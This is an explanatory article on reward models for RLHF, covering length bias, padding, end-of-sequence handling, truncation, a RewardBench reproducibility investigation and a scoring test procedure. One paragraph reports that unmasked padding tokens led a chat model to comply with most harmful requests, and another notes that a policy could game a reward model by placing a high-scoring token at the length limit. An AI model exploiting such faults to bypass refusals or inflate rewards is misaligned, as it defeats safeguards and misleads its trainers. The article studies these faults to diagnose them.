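# Length bias and end-of-sequence handling in reward models

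## How a reward model compares two responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on human choices between responses so that the preferred response gets the higher number, which is why some authors call it a preference model. Comparing two responses to the same prompt takes two runs of the network, one for each response, and a subtraction. Reward models of this kind come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model toward responses people prefer.

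*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the main uses of a reward model's scores. In evaluation, two language models answer the same prompts, and the scores rank them. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. In training, an algorithm adjusts the policy (the language model that writes the responses) so that its responses score higher. Training can amplify a small fault in the scores, because the policy moves toward whatever raises them. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, against an unmodified reward model. The policy's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, while an independent grader's quality rating went from 4.24 to 4.29 on a ten-point scale.

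### From text to a single number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own integer code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Been with GF", which becomes four tokens because the tokenizer splits "Been" in two. The vocabulary also includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which stands for no text and marks where a response stops. Dataset builders append it to each training response so that the model learns to finish.

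Hardware processes many texts at once as a table with one text per row. All rows must have the same length, so software fills the short ones with a padding token, on the left or on the right. Each row also has an attention mask, a list with a one for every real token and a zero for every padding token. Hugging Face's *Glossary* defines the mask as an argument that indicates which tokens the model should attend to. With a correct mask, a response should get the same score however much padding surrounds it. This property is called padding invariance, and real software sometimes violates it.

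Inside the network, each token position ends up with a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. In an ordinary language model a final layer turns this vector into a prediction of the next token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who described OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), removed that layer and trained the remaining network to output one number. The usual replacement is a linear layer, or reward head:

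r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state, w a vector of learned weights and b a constant. This design is still in use. Liu and colleagues give the same formula for the five reward models they studied in 2026. TRL, a common training library, automatically sets the number of outputs to one, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

A response of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states, and the head could turn any of them into a number. By convention, the software uses the output at the last token that isn't padding, normally the EOS token, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. The sample code in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds the position by adding up the ones in the attention mask and subtracting one. Huang and colleagues printed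 the head's output at every position of one short response. It was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token, so the response's score is 0.65. Training applied the loss only at the EOS position, so the other outputs have no defined meaning. A program that read one position too early would still return a plausible number.

### From two scores to a probability

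The rule that links scores to preferences is older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind of item. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks item A over item B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score, the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

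where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.449, and 1/1.449 is about 0.69. The model predicts that people would choose A in roughly 69 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5.

Training works backwards from recorded choices. For each pair, the loss is

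−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the training algorithm changes the network's weights to make its average over the dataset small. If the labeller chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and the pressure on the two scores is more than twice as strong (in proportion to 0.69 rather than 0.31). Nothing in this formula mentions length, correctness or any other property of the text. Whatever feature of the hidden state helps to predict the choices will gain weight in the score, including features that merely tend to accompany good answers.

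Labellers' choices are noisy. In the InstructGPT project, labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model cannot reproduce such labels perfectly, and its probabilities need checking. Huang and colleagues found that their reward models were right more often when the score gap was wider, as the formula implies, but that the predicted probabilities did not match the observed rates well. The 0.69 in the example is therefore an estimate, and the true rate could differ.

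Only the difference between the scores enters the formula and the loss. Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 7.0 and 6.2, which still differ by 0.8, so the preference probability is still 0.69. The constant can also vary by prompt. A reward model could add 5 to every answer about cooking and subtract 3 from every answer about algebra without changing its training loss. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function of the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences.

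Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore not directly comparable. A cooking answer that scores 6 and an algebra answer that scores −2 may be equally good. Zero has no natural meaning either, so Ouyang and colleagues were free to shift their scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero. Two language models that answered the same prompts can be ranked by their average score difference, because each prompt's constant cancels in the subtraction, but averages over different sets of prompts are not guaranteed to be comparable. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons are meaningful only between items, or features of items, that are connected by similar comparisons in the training data. For example, a reward model trained on pairs of poems and, separately, on pairs of proofs has little basis for ranking a poem against a proof.

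Unlike the offset, the scale of the scores affects the predicted probability. Doubling both scores in the example doubles the gap to 1.6 and raises the probability to about 0.83. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to the same predicted probability in two different reward models, but the accuracy of each prediction has to be tested empirically.

### Implicit rewards and LLM judges

Two other methods can score responses in place of a reward model with a head. The first is the implicit reward, which comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy can still score a response by how much more probable it makes that response than a fixed reference model does. The Bradley-Terry rule applies to these scores too, but they come from the probabilities of all the response's tokens, while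 a reward head computes its score from a single position. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same data in the same order. The implicit reward predicted human choices less accurately at all three model sizes they tried. They suspected that one of several reasons was that DPO applies its loss across all the response's tokens rather than at one position.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a question, two answers and written instructions, and replies with a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt with instructions to give a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie, and to ignore the length of the responses. Since an LLM judge usually gives no score, evaluators use the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a given model's responses win. An LLM judge has no reward head to misread, but it can still favour an answer for its length.

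### Length as a companion of quality and as a cause of the score

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as reward models often giving high scores to long responses regardless of how helpful they are. An auditor first sees a correlation between length and score, but this doesn't establish length bias, because a perfectly fair scorer would also produce one if longer answers were usually better.

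Longer responses are often better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, that users sometimes ask for length, and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of length and information content separately, using a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. The judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. But when the researchers repeated the same answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%. They concluded that length affected the judge's preferences mainly through the amount of information in the answer. This suggests that the judge did not simply prefer more tokens,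 but obvious repetition is easy to spot, and fluent filler is harder to tell from content.

Length bias is a score difference caused by length itself, beyond the value of the extra content to the person judging. In the earlier example, A scored 2.0 and B scored 1.2. If A is longer, and 0.5 of the gap reflects an added explanation that the reader wants while the other 0.3 would appear for any filler of the same length, the bias is 0.3. Without it, the model's probability that A is preferred would be about 0.62 instead of 0.69. A would still win, but if its true advantage were −0.1, the same bias would give the worse response the higher score.

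Reber and colleagues formally define the effect of an attribute as the average change in score if that attribute of a response changed and everything else stayed fixed. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate this effect, because it also picks up anything that goes with length in the dataset. On several leading reward models of 2024, this simple comparison gave much larger length effects than their causal estimate did, and they suggested that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such measurement. Later work with controlled pairs does find effects of length, so their result is more a warning about method than evidence that reward models have no length bias. Holding everything else fixed is also hard, because lengthening a text means adding words, which change its content at least slightly.

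Researchers testing for length bias choose which aspect of quality to hold constant. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, and 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a mechanical truncation of a complete one. All five LLM judges, models from 2024 and 2025, picked the complete answer in 88 to 100% of the truncated pairs. Their results differed on the expanded pairs, where the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts in favor of the shorter answer, and it may not be a bias, since a reader may reasonably think filler makes an answer worse.

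*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) holds correctness fixed when assessing length bias. It aims for equally correct answers to receive the same score regardless of length, so that verbosity alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. It does not seek "global length neutrality". By this standard, an older reward model tested in the paper rewarded verbosity, while several recent ones penalised it so heavily that some short wrong answers outscored long correct ones. A penalty of that size is hard to justify as a reader's dislike of filler, so length bias can favour short answers as well as long ones.

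## Where the score is read, and how padding and truncation move it

Padding a response with EOS tokens leaves its score unchanged if the attention mask hides the added tokens and the software takes the output at the response's original last token. If either condition fails, the score can change. In one common configuration, the software gives two different responses the same score.

The effects of these faults depend on response length. In a batch, the shortest text gets the most padding and the longest gets none, while truncation affects only texts over the limit. A software error can therefore affect long and short responses differently, and an auditor who looks only at the scores could mistake the difference for length bias.

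### Right padding, left padding and extra EOS tokens

Most current reward models are causal models, which use a causal mask to keep later tokens from affecting each hidden state. The attention mask is separate and is applied in addition to the causal mask, as a reply in the forum thread *Does the transformers Trainer.train() automatically set positional attention masks?* explains.

Suppose a text occupies positions 0 to 8, with its EOS token at 8, and the software adds padding at 9, 10 and 11. The hidden state at position 8 cannot depend on anything to its right, so in exact arithmetic the output there is the same with any amount of padding, even if the attention mask is missing. The main risk with right padding is that the software reads the output at the wrong position.

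With left padding, the filler comes first, so every real token could attend to it if the attention mask didn't prevent this. Padding also shifts position numbers, so three padding tokens on the left move the first real token from position 0 to position 3 unless the program renumbers the text. This changes the network's input in a model that has a learned vector for each absolute position. Llama and many other models instead use rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens, so shifting all tokens equally has no effect apart from rounding. A scoring script by the GitHub user vwxyzjn, whose account also hosts Huang and colleagues' code, avoids the problem by numbering each token by how many real tokens precede it.

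Huang and colleagues measured how the padding side affects the score. They trained their reward models on prompts joined to responses and padded on the right to 638 tokens. During policy training, the reward model instead received prompts left-padded to 512 tokens, followed by responses of up to 53 tokens, because a policy needs left-padded prompts to generate responses in batches. With adjusted attention masks, the average score of their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model differed by about 0.0005 between the two layouts. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so a shift of that size in a score gap changes the preference probability by less than 0.0002. Larger shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a test should also record the largest change on any single text.

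If the attention mask marks extra EOS tokens as real, the model processes them as input rather than padding, so a response followed by two EOS tokens is a different input from the same response followed by one. If the software reads the score at the second EOS token, the score will generally differ, and the head has not been trained to score that token unless the training data contained doubled endings.

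Padding tokens can seriously disrupt a language model when the attention mask doesn't hide them. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by putting between 1 and 128 padding tokens in front of prompts and deliberately setting the attention mask to treat them as real text. The hidden states moved most in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models. In both Llama 2 models and the smallest first-generation Qwen, output quality dropped sharply starting at four padding tokens. When asked "Are you a human?", the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave a normal answer with four padding tokens, an empty one with eight and gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models were robust to the padding. Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them with 128.

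The study did not test reward models, but a reward head computes its score from the same kind of hidden state, so unmasked left padding should change scores too. The size of the effect could differ greatly between reward models.

Himelstein and colleagues warn that Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library treats padding as real input if the caller omits the attention mask, so scoring code should pass the mask explicitly. Leaving it out is an easy mistake because Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation says of the token input that "Padding will be ignored by default".

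### Rules for finding the last token

Software uses three rules to find where to read the score, and they give the same position only when the text is padded on the right with a dedicated padding token.

Lambert's sample code uses the counting rule, which reads the score at the position equal to the number of real tokens minus one. This works only with right padding. If three padding tokens precede nine real ones, the rule gives position 8, counting from zero, which holds the sixth real token instead of the ninth. Sun, in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, removed a version of this rule from BioGPT, the last decoder model in Transformers to use it. With left padding, BioGPT's classification head had been returning wrong outputs without an error.

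The first-padding rule takes the position of the first padding token and subtracts one. Huang and colleagues used it, and an error trace in the forum thread *Throwing Error for AutoModelForSequence Classification* shows it in the older Transformers code for Llama. If the row has no padding, the result is −1, which the code converts to the last position in the row. This conversion also happens to work for left padding, where the first padding token is at position 0. It fails when a row has padding on both sides, because the last position is then padding. This occurs when a left-padded prompt is followed by a right-padded response. The script by vwxyzjn handles this case by looking for padding only after the end of the prompt.

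The last-token rule takes the rightmost token that differs from the padding token. Transformers switched to it in early 2025. The GitHub user Rocketknight1 (2025) proposed the change for the model classes that most open reward models use in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, and a reviewer approved it on 30 January. The project's *release notes* (2025) date version 4.49 to 17 February, so it is probably the first regular release with the new rule. The current source file from Hugging Face (2025) contains the rule, and the documentation for version 5.12 links Llama's classification head to that file. Anyone reproducing an older result therefore needs to know which version of the library produced it.

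Both the older Llama code and the current file choose the position by comparing each token's ID with the padding ID in the model's configuration, not by using the attention mask. If a developer gives the tokenizer a new padding token but leaves the old ID in the configuration, the software doesn't detect the padding and scores every right-padded text at its last padding token. Hugging Face's Llama 2 instructions therefore include both adding the token and updating the configuration. If the configuration has no padding ID, the current software will not score more than one text at a time, which is safer than returning a wrong score.

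### When padding and EOS share one symbol

Some language models, including Llama 2, come without a padding token, and developers often reuse the EOS token instead. Huang and colleagues advise against this and use a dedicated padding token. They mainly worry that the policy may never learn to stop, but sharing the token also complicates scoring, because the real EOS token and the padding have the same token ID and can't be distinguished by comparing IDs.

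A sequence might have a four-token question at positions 0 to 3, a four-token answer at 4 to 7, an EOS token at 8, and three padding tokens at 9 to 11 that use the same symbol as EOS. The first-padding rule finds that symbol at position 8 and selects 7. The last-token rule skips everything from 8 onward and also selects 7. Both rules therefore read the score at the last token of the answer's text, one token before EOS.

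Huang and colleagues printed the outputs for one short response, and there this error would replace the score of 0.65 with 0.24. They found that outputs before the EOS token were almost always negative in their models, so reading early would usually lower the score. The drop can differ between responses, so it does not reliably cancel when two are compared.

The error can be much worse in a conversation with several turns. Suppose the first question and reply occupy positions 0 to 7, and the reply's EOS token is at 8. A second question occupies 9 to 12 and the final response 13 to 17, followed by its EOS token at 18 and two padding tokens at 19 and 20. The first-padding rule finds the EOS symbol at 8 and selects 7, before the final response begins. In a causal model, the hidden state at 7 depends only on the first question and reply, which both candidate responses share. Their scores are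 therefore equal, and the predicted preference is 0.5 whatever the candidates contain. The last-token rule selects 17, which is one token early but still inside the response. Some chat formats also end the user's turns with the EOS symbol, and there the first-padding rule produces ties even for a single question.

| Layout, with one symbol for padding and EOS | Actual EOS position | First-padding rule | Last-token rule |
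|---|---|---|---|
| One question, three padding tokens on the right | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| One question, no padding | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| One question, three padding tokens on the left | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Two questions, two padding tokens on the right | 18 | 7 | 17 |

With a separate padding symbol, both rules give the actual EOS position in all four layouts.

The cases in the second and third rows of the table can occur in the same batch. With left padding, the longest text has no padding, so the first-padding rule scores it one token early and scores all the shorter ones at their EOS tokens. If early outputs are lower, as in Huang and colleagues' models, the longest response in each batch loses points for a reason unrelated to its content. When the software scores the same texts one at a time, it takes every score one token early, so a response's score also depends on the batch size.

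Training and scoring need to use the same position, so an early position isn't always a mistake. If the same software chose that position during training, the head learned to score the last token of the text, and switching to the EOS token would introduce an error. Users have found this convention confusing. One asked on a forum whether the final token should be an EOS in Llama classifiers, and pointed out that the choice makes no difference with a shared symbol.

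Custom scoring code can avoid the ambiguity by taking the last position where the attention mask is 1. The Transformers developers fixed a warning about wrong padding during text generation in a similar way. The warning checked only whether a text's last token matched the padding token, so it misfired for Qwen3, where padding and EOS shared a token. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* makes the check use the attention mask when one is available. But the mask has to come from the step that added the padding. A program that builds it afterwards by comparing token IDs, as the script by vwxyzjn does, would mask out the real EOS token whenever EOS and padding share an ID.

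### What the end token contributes

Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares preference models trained with and without an end-of-context token after every text. In the models with the token, the score came from the output at that token. The researchers used the vocabulary's start-of-sequence symbol as the token and noted that many other symbols would work. Adding it visibly improved performance on all the datasets they tried, whether or not the model had first gone through preference training on other data.

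The researchers hypothesized two reasons but did not test them separately. First, one or two added words can reverse the meaning of a statement, so a model that knows where the text stops can score it with more confidence. For example, "I would recommend it" becomes a complaint if the next words are "to nobody". Second, without an end token, the model has to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might end, instead of only where it does.

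The models compared each handled the EOS token the same way in training and in use. A reward model trained to score at an EOS token will probably do worse on text without one than a model trained without end tokens, because it was never trained to score at any other token.

### Truncation of long inputs

Truncation is a common way for an input to lose its EOS token. When a prompt and response together exceed the maximum length, the usual setting cuts tokens from the right, starting with the end of the response. The software then reads the score at the last remaining token. Long responses are truncated more often than short ones, so the effect can resemble a length penalty.

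Long prompts can cause a different failure. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens and the prompt alone has 2,100. Truncating from the right removes both responses and leaves the same 2,048 prompt tokens for each candidate, so the comparison carries no information.

Huang and colleagues shorten the prompt before adding the response. If a Reddit post exceeds their limit of 512 tokens, they remove its last paragraph, which in one example cut the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Both candidate responses keep their full text and EOS token, and both follow the same shortened prompt. Truncating the combined prompt and response from the left also keeps the EOS token, but it removes more of the prompt when the response is longer, so the two candidates no longer follow the same prompt text.

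### The RewardBench case

RewardBench is a benchmark with software that measures how often a reward model agrees with recorded preferences. A user noticed that one model's accuracy on the UltraFeedback dataset changed with the batch size, from 0.429 with one text at a time to 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes the investigation, which found several separate problems.

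Identical texts received different scores even without padding. The investigators put five copies of one text into a batch and scored them in 16-bit precision with a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of network without a causal mask. The scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. By the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap corresponds to a probability of 0.68 that people would prefer the highest-scoring copy to the lowest-scoring one.

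Rounding the final score explains almost none of this spread, since neighbouring 16-bit values in that range are at most about 0.002 apart. Batching doesn't inherently cause it either, because a reward model based on GPT-NeoX gave all five copies in a batch the same score, −1.1133. Interconnects attributes the DeBERTa result to missing batch support in Transformers, which produced no warning. Another possible cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A model accidentally left in training mode would also give identical copies different scores.

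Truncation caused a second problem in a Mistral-based reward model whose padding and EOS tokens share an ID. In one batch of five texts, three had left padding and ended correctly in an EOS token. The other two were too long, so the tokenizer cut off their ends and left them without a final EOS token, even though the setting that adds one was on.

The investigators then repeated the user's experiment on 985 pairs with Beaver-7B-cost. Accuracy was 0.431 (425 correct pairs) at batch size 1 and 0.477 (470 correct pairs) at batch size 5. Low accuracy is unsurprising because the model estimates how harmful a response is, while the dataset is about general quality. The average scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed by less than 0.001 between batch sizes. A net change of 45 correct pairs with almost no change in the averages suggests that the two responses in many pairs had equal or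 nearly equal scores.

The results became more stable when the investigators turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left. Accuracy then stayed between 0.465 and 0.479 for batch sizes from 1 to 20. At batch size 1, it rose from 0.431 to 0.466. A single text normally needs no padding, so the new padding side is unlikely to explain that rise, and turning truncation off is the better candidate. If truncation had made the two texts in some pairs identical, they would tie when scored one at a time, and a program that requires a strictly higher score for the chosen response would count each tie as an error. In larger batches, tiny numerical differences would break some of the ties in favor of the chosen response. This explanation fits the figures, but Interconnects gives no count of ties to confirm it.

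Some variation remained after both changes. Between batch sizes 1 and 20, a strong reward model went from 753 correct pairs to 764, an older OpenAssistant model from 581 to 591, and Beaver-7B-cost, now with the correct chat template, from 445 to 454. Interconnects suggests that models with a wider average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses should be less sensitive to numerical noise. These three models had average gaps of about 2.6, 0.8 and −0.2, yet their counts changed by nearly the same amount, so the results give little support to that idea.

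Numerical precision accounts for part of the remaining differences. Interconnects found that avoiding 16-bit arithmetic reduced them but did not remove them, and it describes a 1 to 3% error as unavoidable in most accuracy results. A one-point difference between two reward models on a dataset of this size is therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially if the batch sizes or software versions differed.

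The chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, had a much larger effect on the scores themselves. Beaver-7B-cost's average score for chosen responses was 2.68 with the wrong template and 3.61 with the correct one. An auditor should make sure the template is correct before looking for padding errors, because changing the template changes the input.

### A test procedure

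The following tests need one complete response with a single EOS token, and the model should run in 32-bit precision and in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off. Printing the position that the software selects and the token there makes it possible to check that both match those used in training. A change in score can be judged by its effect on the preference probability, which moves by at most 0.0025 when the score gap shifts by 0.01 but can move by almost 0.1 when the gap shifts by 0.4.

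1. Score the response alone twice, then score five copies of it in one batch. The scores should agree apart from rounding. If the two solo runs differ noticeably, suspect dropout or another source of randomness. If only the copies differ, the fault lies in the batching. Padding cannot be the cause, since no text has any.

2. Put the response in a batch with a longer text and pad on the right. In a causal model, a clear change from the solo score means that the software selected the wrong position. In a model without a causal mask, such as DeBERTa, a missing attention mask could also be responsible.

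3. Repeat the test with padding on the left, using several amounts, such as 1, 8 and 128 tokens. A difference of the size that Huang and colleagues found is harmless. A large one points to the mask, the position numbers or the position rule. One amount is not enough, since Llama 2's answers in Himelstein and colleagues' study survived four visible padding tokens and failed at eight. Faults of this kind still turn up in new software: a user's *Bug Report* about left padding in Gemma 4 12B, a language model, includes a script that compares padded and solo outputs in a similar way.

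4. Add a second EOS token and mark it as real in the attention mask. The score should normally change, because the input is different. An exactly equal score suggests that the software treats EOS tokens as padding and has skipped the real one too. Interconnects notes that some tokenizer settings add a second EOS token by accident and expects only small problems from it; the size of the change here shows whether that holds for a particular model.

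5. Remove the EOS token. The score should change again, and the size of the change shows how much a response could gain or lose by being cut off at that point. An exactly equal score means that the software was already taking the output at the last token of the text.

6. Extend the response beyond the length limit, score it, then rewrite only its last sentence and score it again. Equal scores mean that truncation removed the sentence before the model received it. If the scores differ, check that the input still ends in an EOS token and still contains the whole prompt, because truncation from the left passes the first check and fails the second.

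## Unfinished responses and comparisons of unequal length

A language model writes one token at a time until it produces an EOS token or reaches a limit set by the software. A response that reaches the limit is cut off, often in the middle of a sentence. Such limits are a normal part of training. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe a maximum length as the practical way to guarantee that every response ends.

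### Why an unfinished response has no defined score

Training applies the loss only at the final token, so a reward model's outputs at earlier positions have no defined meaning. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model with the lowest possible loss on complete responses can assign any score to a partial one. In their example, the model outputs 0 at every position before the last and the correct score at the end, so it compares complete responses perfectly but provides no information about unfinished ones.

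Real outputs are rarely zero, and in Huang and colleagues' models nearly all outputs before the EOS token were negative. In the short summary they printed, the outputs drop to −7.04 at the fifth token and end with −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and, at the EOS token, 0.65. If the limit had cut this summary four tokens early, software that reads the output at the last token would have returned −4.63 instead of 0.65. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap of 5.28 corresponds to a 99.5% probability of preferring the complete summary to the truncated one. The gap would be 2.48 if the cut came two tokens later, and 0.41 if only the EOS token were missing.

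These low scores are not a reliable sign that a text is incomplete. In another example, Huang and colleagues scored several responses to one Reddit post. A repetitive response from a language model without fine-tuning, cut off mid-sentence, got −6.72. A response from a DPO-trained model, also printed without an EOS token, got 1.35, while the human-written reference summary, which ended properly, got −1.66.

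*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) measured the problem on seven newer reward models, trained in the ordinary way from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models picked the preferred response in 83.9 to 93.5% of pairs when their output was read at the last token, but in only 48.0 to 60.1% when it was read halfway through each response. Guessing would give 50%. Some loss is inevitable when half the text is missing, but other training methods get much higher accuracy from the same halves.

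### What to do with a response that hits the limit

The training software can score an unfinished response as it stands, discard it, or replace its score with a fixed penalty.

Scoring an unfinished response as it stands trains the policy to maximize whatever score the reward model gives mid-text. With Huang and colleagues' models, this would usually penalize the response, but erratically. A policy could avoid most of the penalty by placing a high-scoring token, such as the question mark that scored 0.24, exactly at the length limit.

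Discarding unfinished responses keeps these numbers out of training, but it doesn't penalize the policy for failing to stop. A policy that hits the length limit on half its prompts learns only from the other half, which probably includes most of the prompts with short answers. Discarding can also distort an evaluation. If model X always finishes and model Y hits the limit on the hardest tenth of the prompts, a comparison limited to prompts that both finished leaves out Y's failures.

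Replacing the score of every unfinished response with a fixed penalty encourages the policy to finish, as long as the penalty is lower than the score of a finished response. It doesn't affect length below the limit, since finished responses of 20 and 50 tokens both keep their own scores. But because all unfinished responses score the same, the policy can't learn that a nearly complete answer is better than gibberish. Subtracting a fixed amount from each score instead would preserve differences between unfinished responses, but the reward model was never trained to give those responses meaningful scores.

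The effect of the penalty depends on how it compares with the other scores, and Bradley-Terry training does not fix their offset. Huang and colleagues shift their scores so that the reference summaries average zero, which puts a penalty of −1 one point below the average reference. In the Reddit example, however, a properly finished response from their fine-tuned model scored −3.42, so a policy that could do no better on that post would gain 2.42 points by never stopping. The offset can also differ between prompts, so −1 may be well below the scores of finished responses on one prompt and above them on another. Comparing the penalty with the lowest finished scores for each prompt, rather than with the overall average, would reveal this.

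### The EOS trick

Huang and colleagues call the fixed penalty the "EOS trick". They were reproducing a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Every summary from OpenAI's original model was under 48 tokens and ended with an EOS token, and Huang and colleagues tried to work out why.

They suspected that the procedure had three steps. First, the policy samples exactly 48 tokens for every post, continuing even after it produces an EOS token. Second, the software replaces everything after the EOS token with padding and sends the result to the reward model. Third, if the 48 tokens contain no EOS token, the software sets the score to −1.

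Huang and colleagues cite specific lines of OpenAI's code for the sampling and the cutting, but not for the −1. They only "suspect" that Stiennon and colleagues used the −1, because Ziegler and colleagues described an analogous procedure in 2019. This is not enough evidence to call the −1 a documented part of OpenAI's 2020 summarization method.

The reproduction used a limit of 53 tokens because its tokenizer splits text differently. Its final models always ended their summaries with an EOS token, which the researchers attribute to using separate EOS and padding tokens. They also used the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much either measure contributed.

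The trick suited this task because the reference summaries were also at most 48 tokens long. On open-ended questions, a good answer may need to be longer than the limit, and the same penalty would then teach the policy to leave things out.

### How a model fails to learn to stop

A penalty for a missing EOS token can teach a policy to stop only if the policy sometimes produces that token. The policy normally learns to produce it earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, where it is trained to predict each next token of example responses. The loss at this stage excludes padding, because the policy does not need to learn to generate it.

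Suppose a training example has six text tokens, an end-of-sequence (EOS) token and three padding tokens. The loss should cover the six text tokens and the EOS token. If EOS and padding share a symbol, and the software masks every position with that symbol, the loss covers only the text tokens, so the model is never trained to predict EOS. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often keeps generating summary text without stopping, and that this could worsen the tendency of RLHF models to write at length.

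The fault can also make later reinforcement learning ineffective. If nearly every response hits the limit, nearly every score is −1, and the policy has almost no differences in score to learn from. It is therefore worth checking, before reinforcement learning starts, what share of responses reach the limit. Developers can prevent the fault by building the loss mask from the known length of each text or by using a separate padding token, as Huang and colleagues do. They suspect that the choice of end symbol matters little, provided that every example ends with one.

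### Token rewards and what comes after EOS

Some methods give every token its own reward and add the rewards up. Unequal length then matters even when both responses finish properly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the Bradley-Terry rule for this case as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of A's N token rewards − sum of B's M token rewards)

where N and M can differ. They assume that both responses start from the same prompt and end with an EOS token, "from which future rewards are zero". In reinforcement learning, a situation that never changes once reached is called an absorbing state. Han and Hu use the same convention in their October 2026 paper: the EOS token leads to an absorbing state with no reward.

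With a standard reward model, the convention is easy to overlook because the EOS token receives the whole score and every other token receives 0, so the sum equals the score at any length. An unfinished response has no EOS token, so its sum is 0. Zero has no natural meaning on this scale, so leaving the sum there is also a choice of penalty.

The convention matters more when every token receives a reward. Suppose response A has three tokens with a reward of 0.5 each and response B has five with a reward of 0.2 each, counting the EOS tokens. The totals are 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.62. Adding 0.5 to every token's reward raises the totals to 3.0 for A and 3.5 for B, and the probability falls to 0.38.

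| Token rewards | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.0 | A by 0.5 |
| 0.5 added to every token | 3.0 | 3.5 | B by 0.5 |
| The same, with A padded by two EOS steps worth 0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | B by 0.5 |
| The same, with 0.5 for each padded step too | 4.0 | 3.5 | A by 0.5 |

Adding a constant c to every token's score changes A's lead by c × (N − M). This rewards length when c is positive and penalizes it when c is negative, whereas a constant added once to each response's total score cancels in the comparison. In the example, B wins for any c above 0.25.

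Padding A to five steps doesn't change its total if the added steps earn zero. If each added step earns the same constant 0.5 as the other tokens, both responses receive it five times and A again leads by 0.5. Padding responses to equal length is therefore harmless only if there is a stated convention for the reward after EOS and the code follows it.

When the constant cancels, the comparisons cannot determine its value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simple maze where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward leaves all comparisons between paths of equal length unchanged, but each step's reward is now +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. A positive reward for every token would likewise encourage a language model to postpone its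 EOS token.

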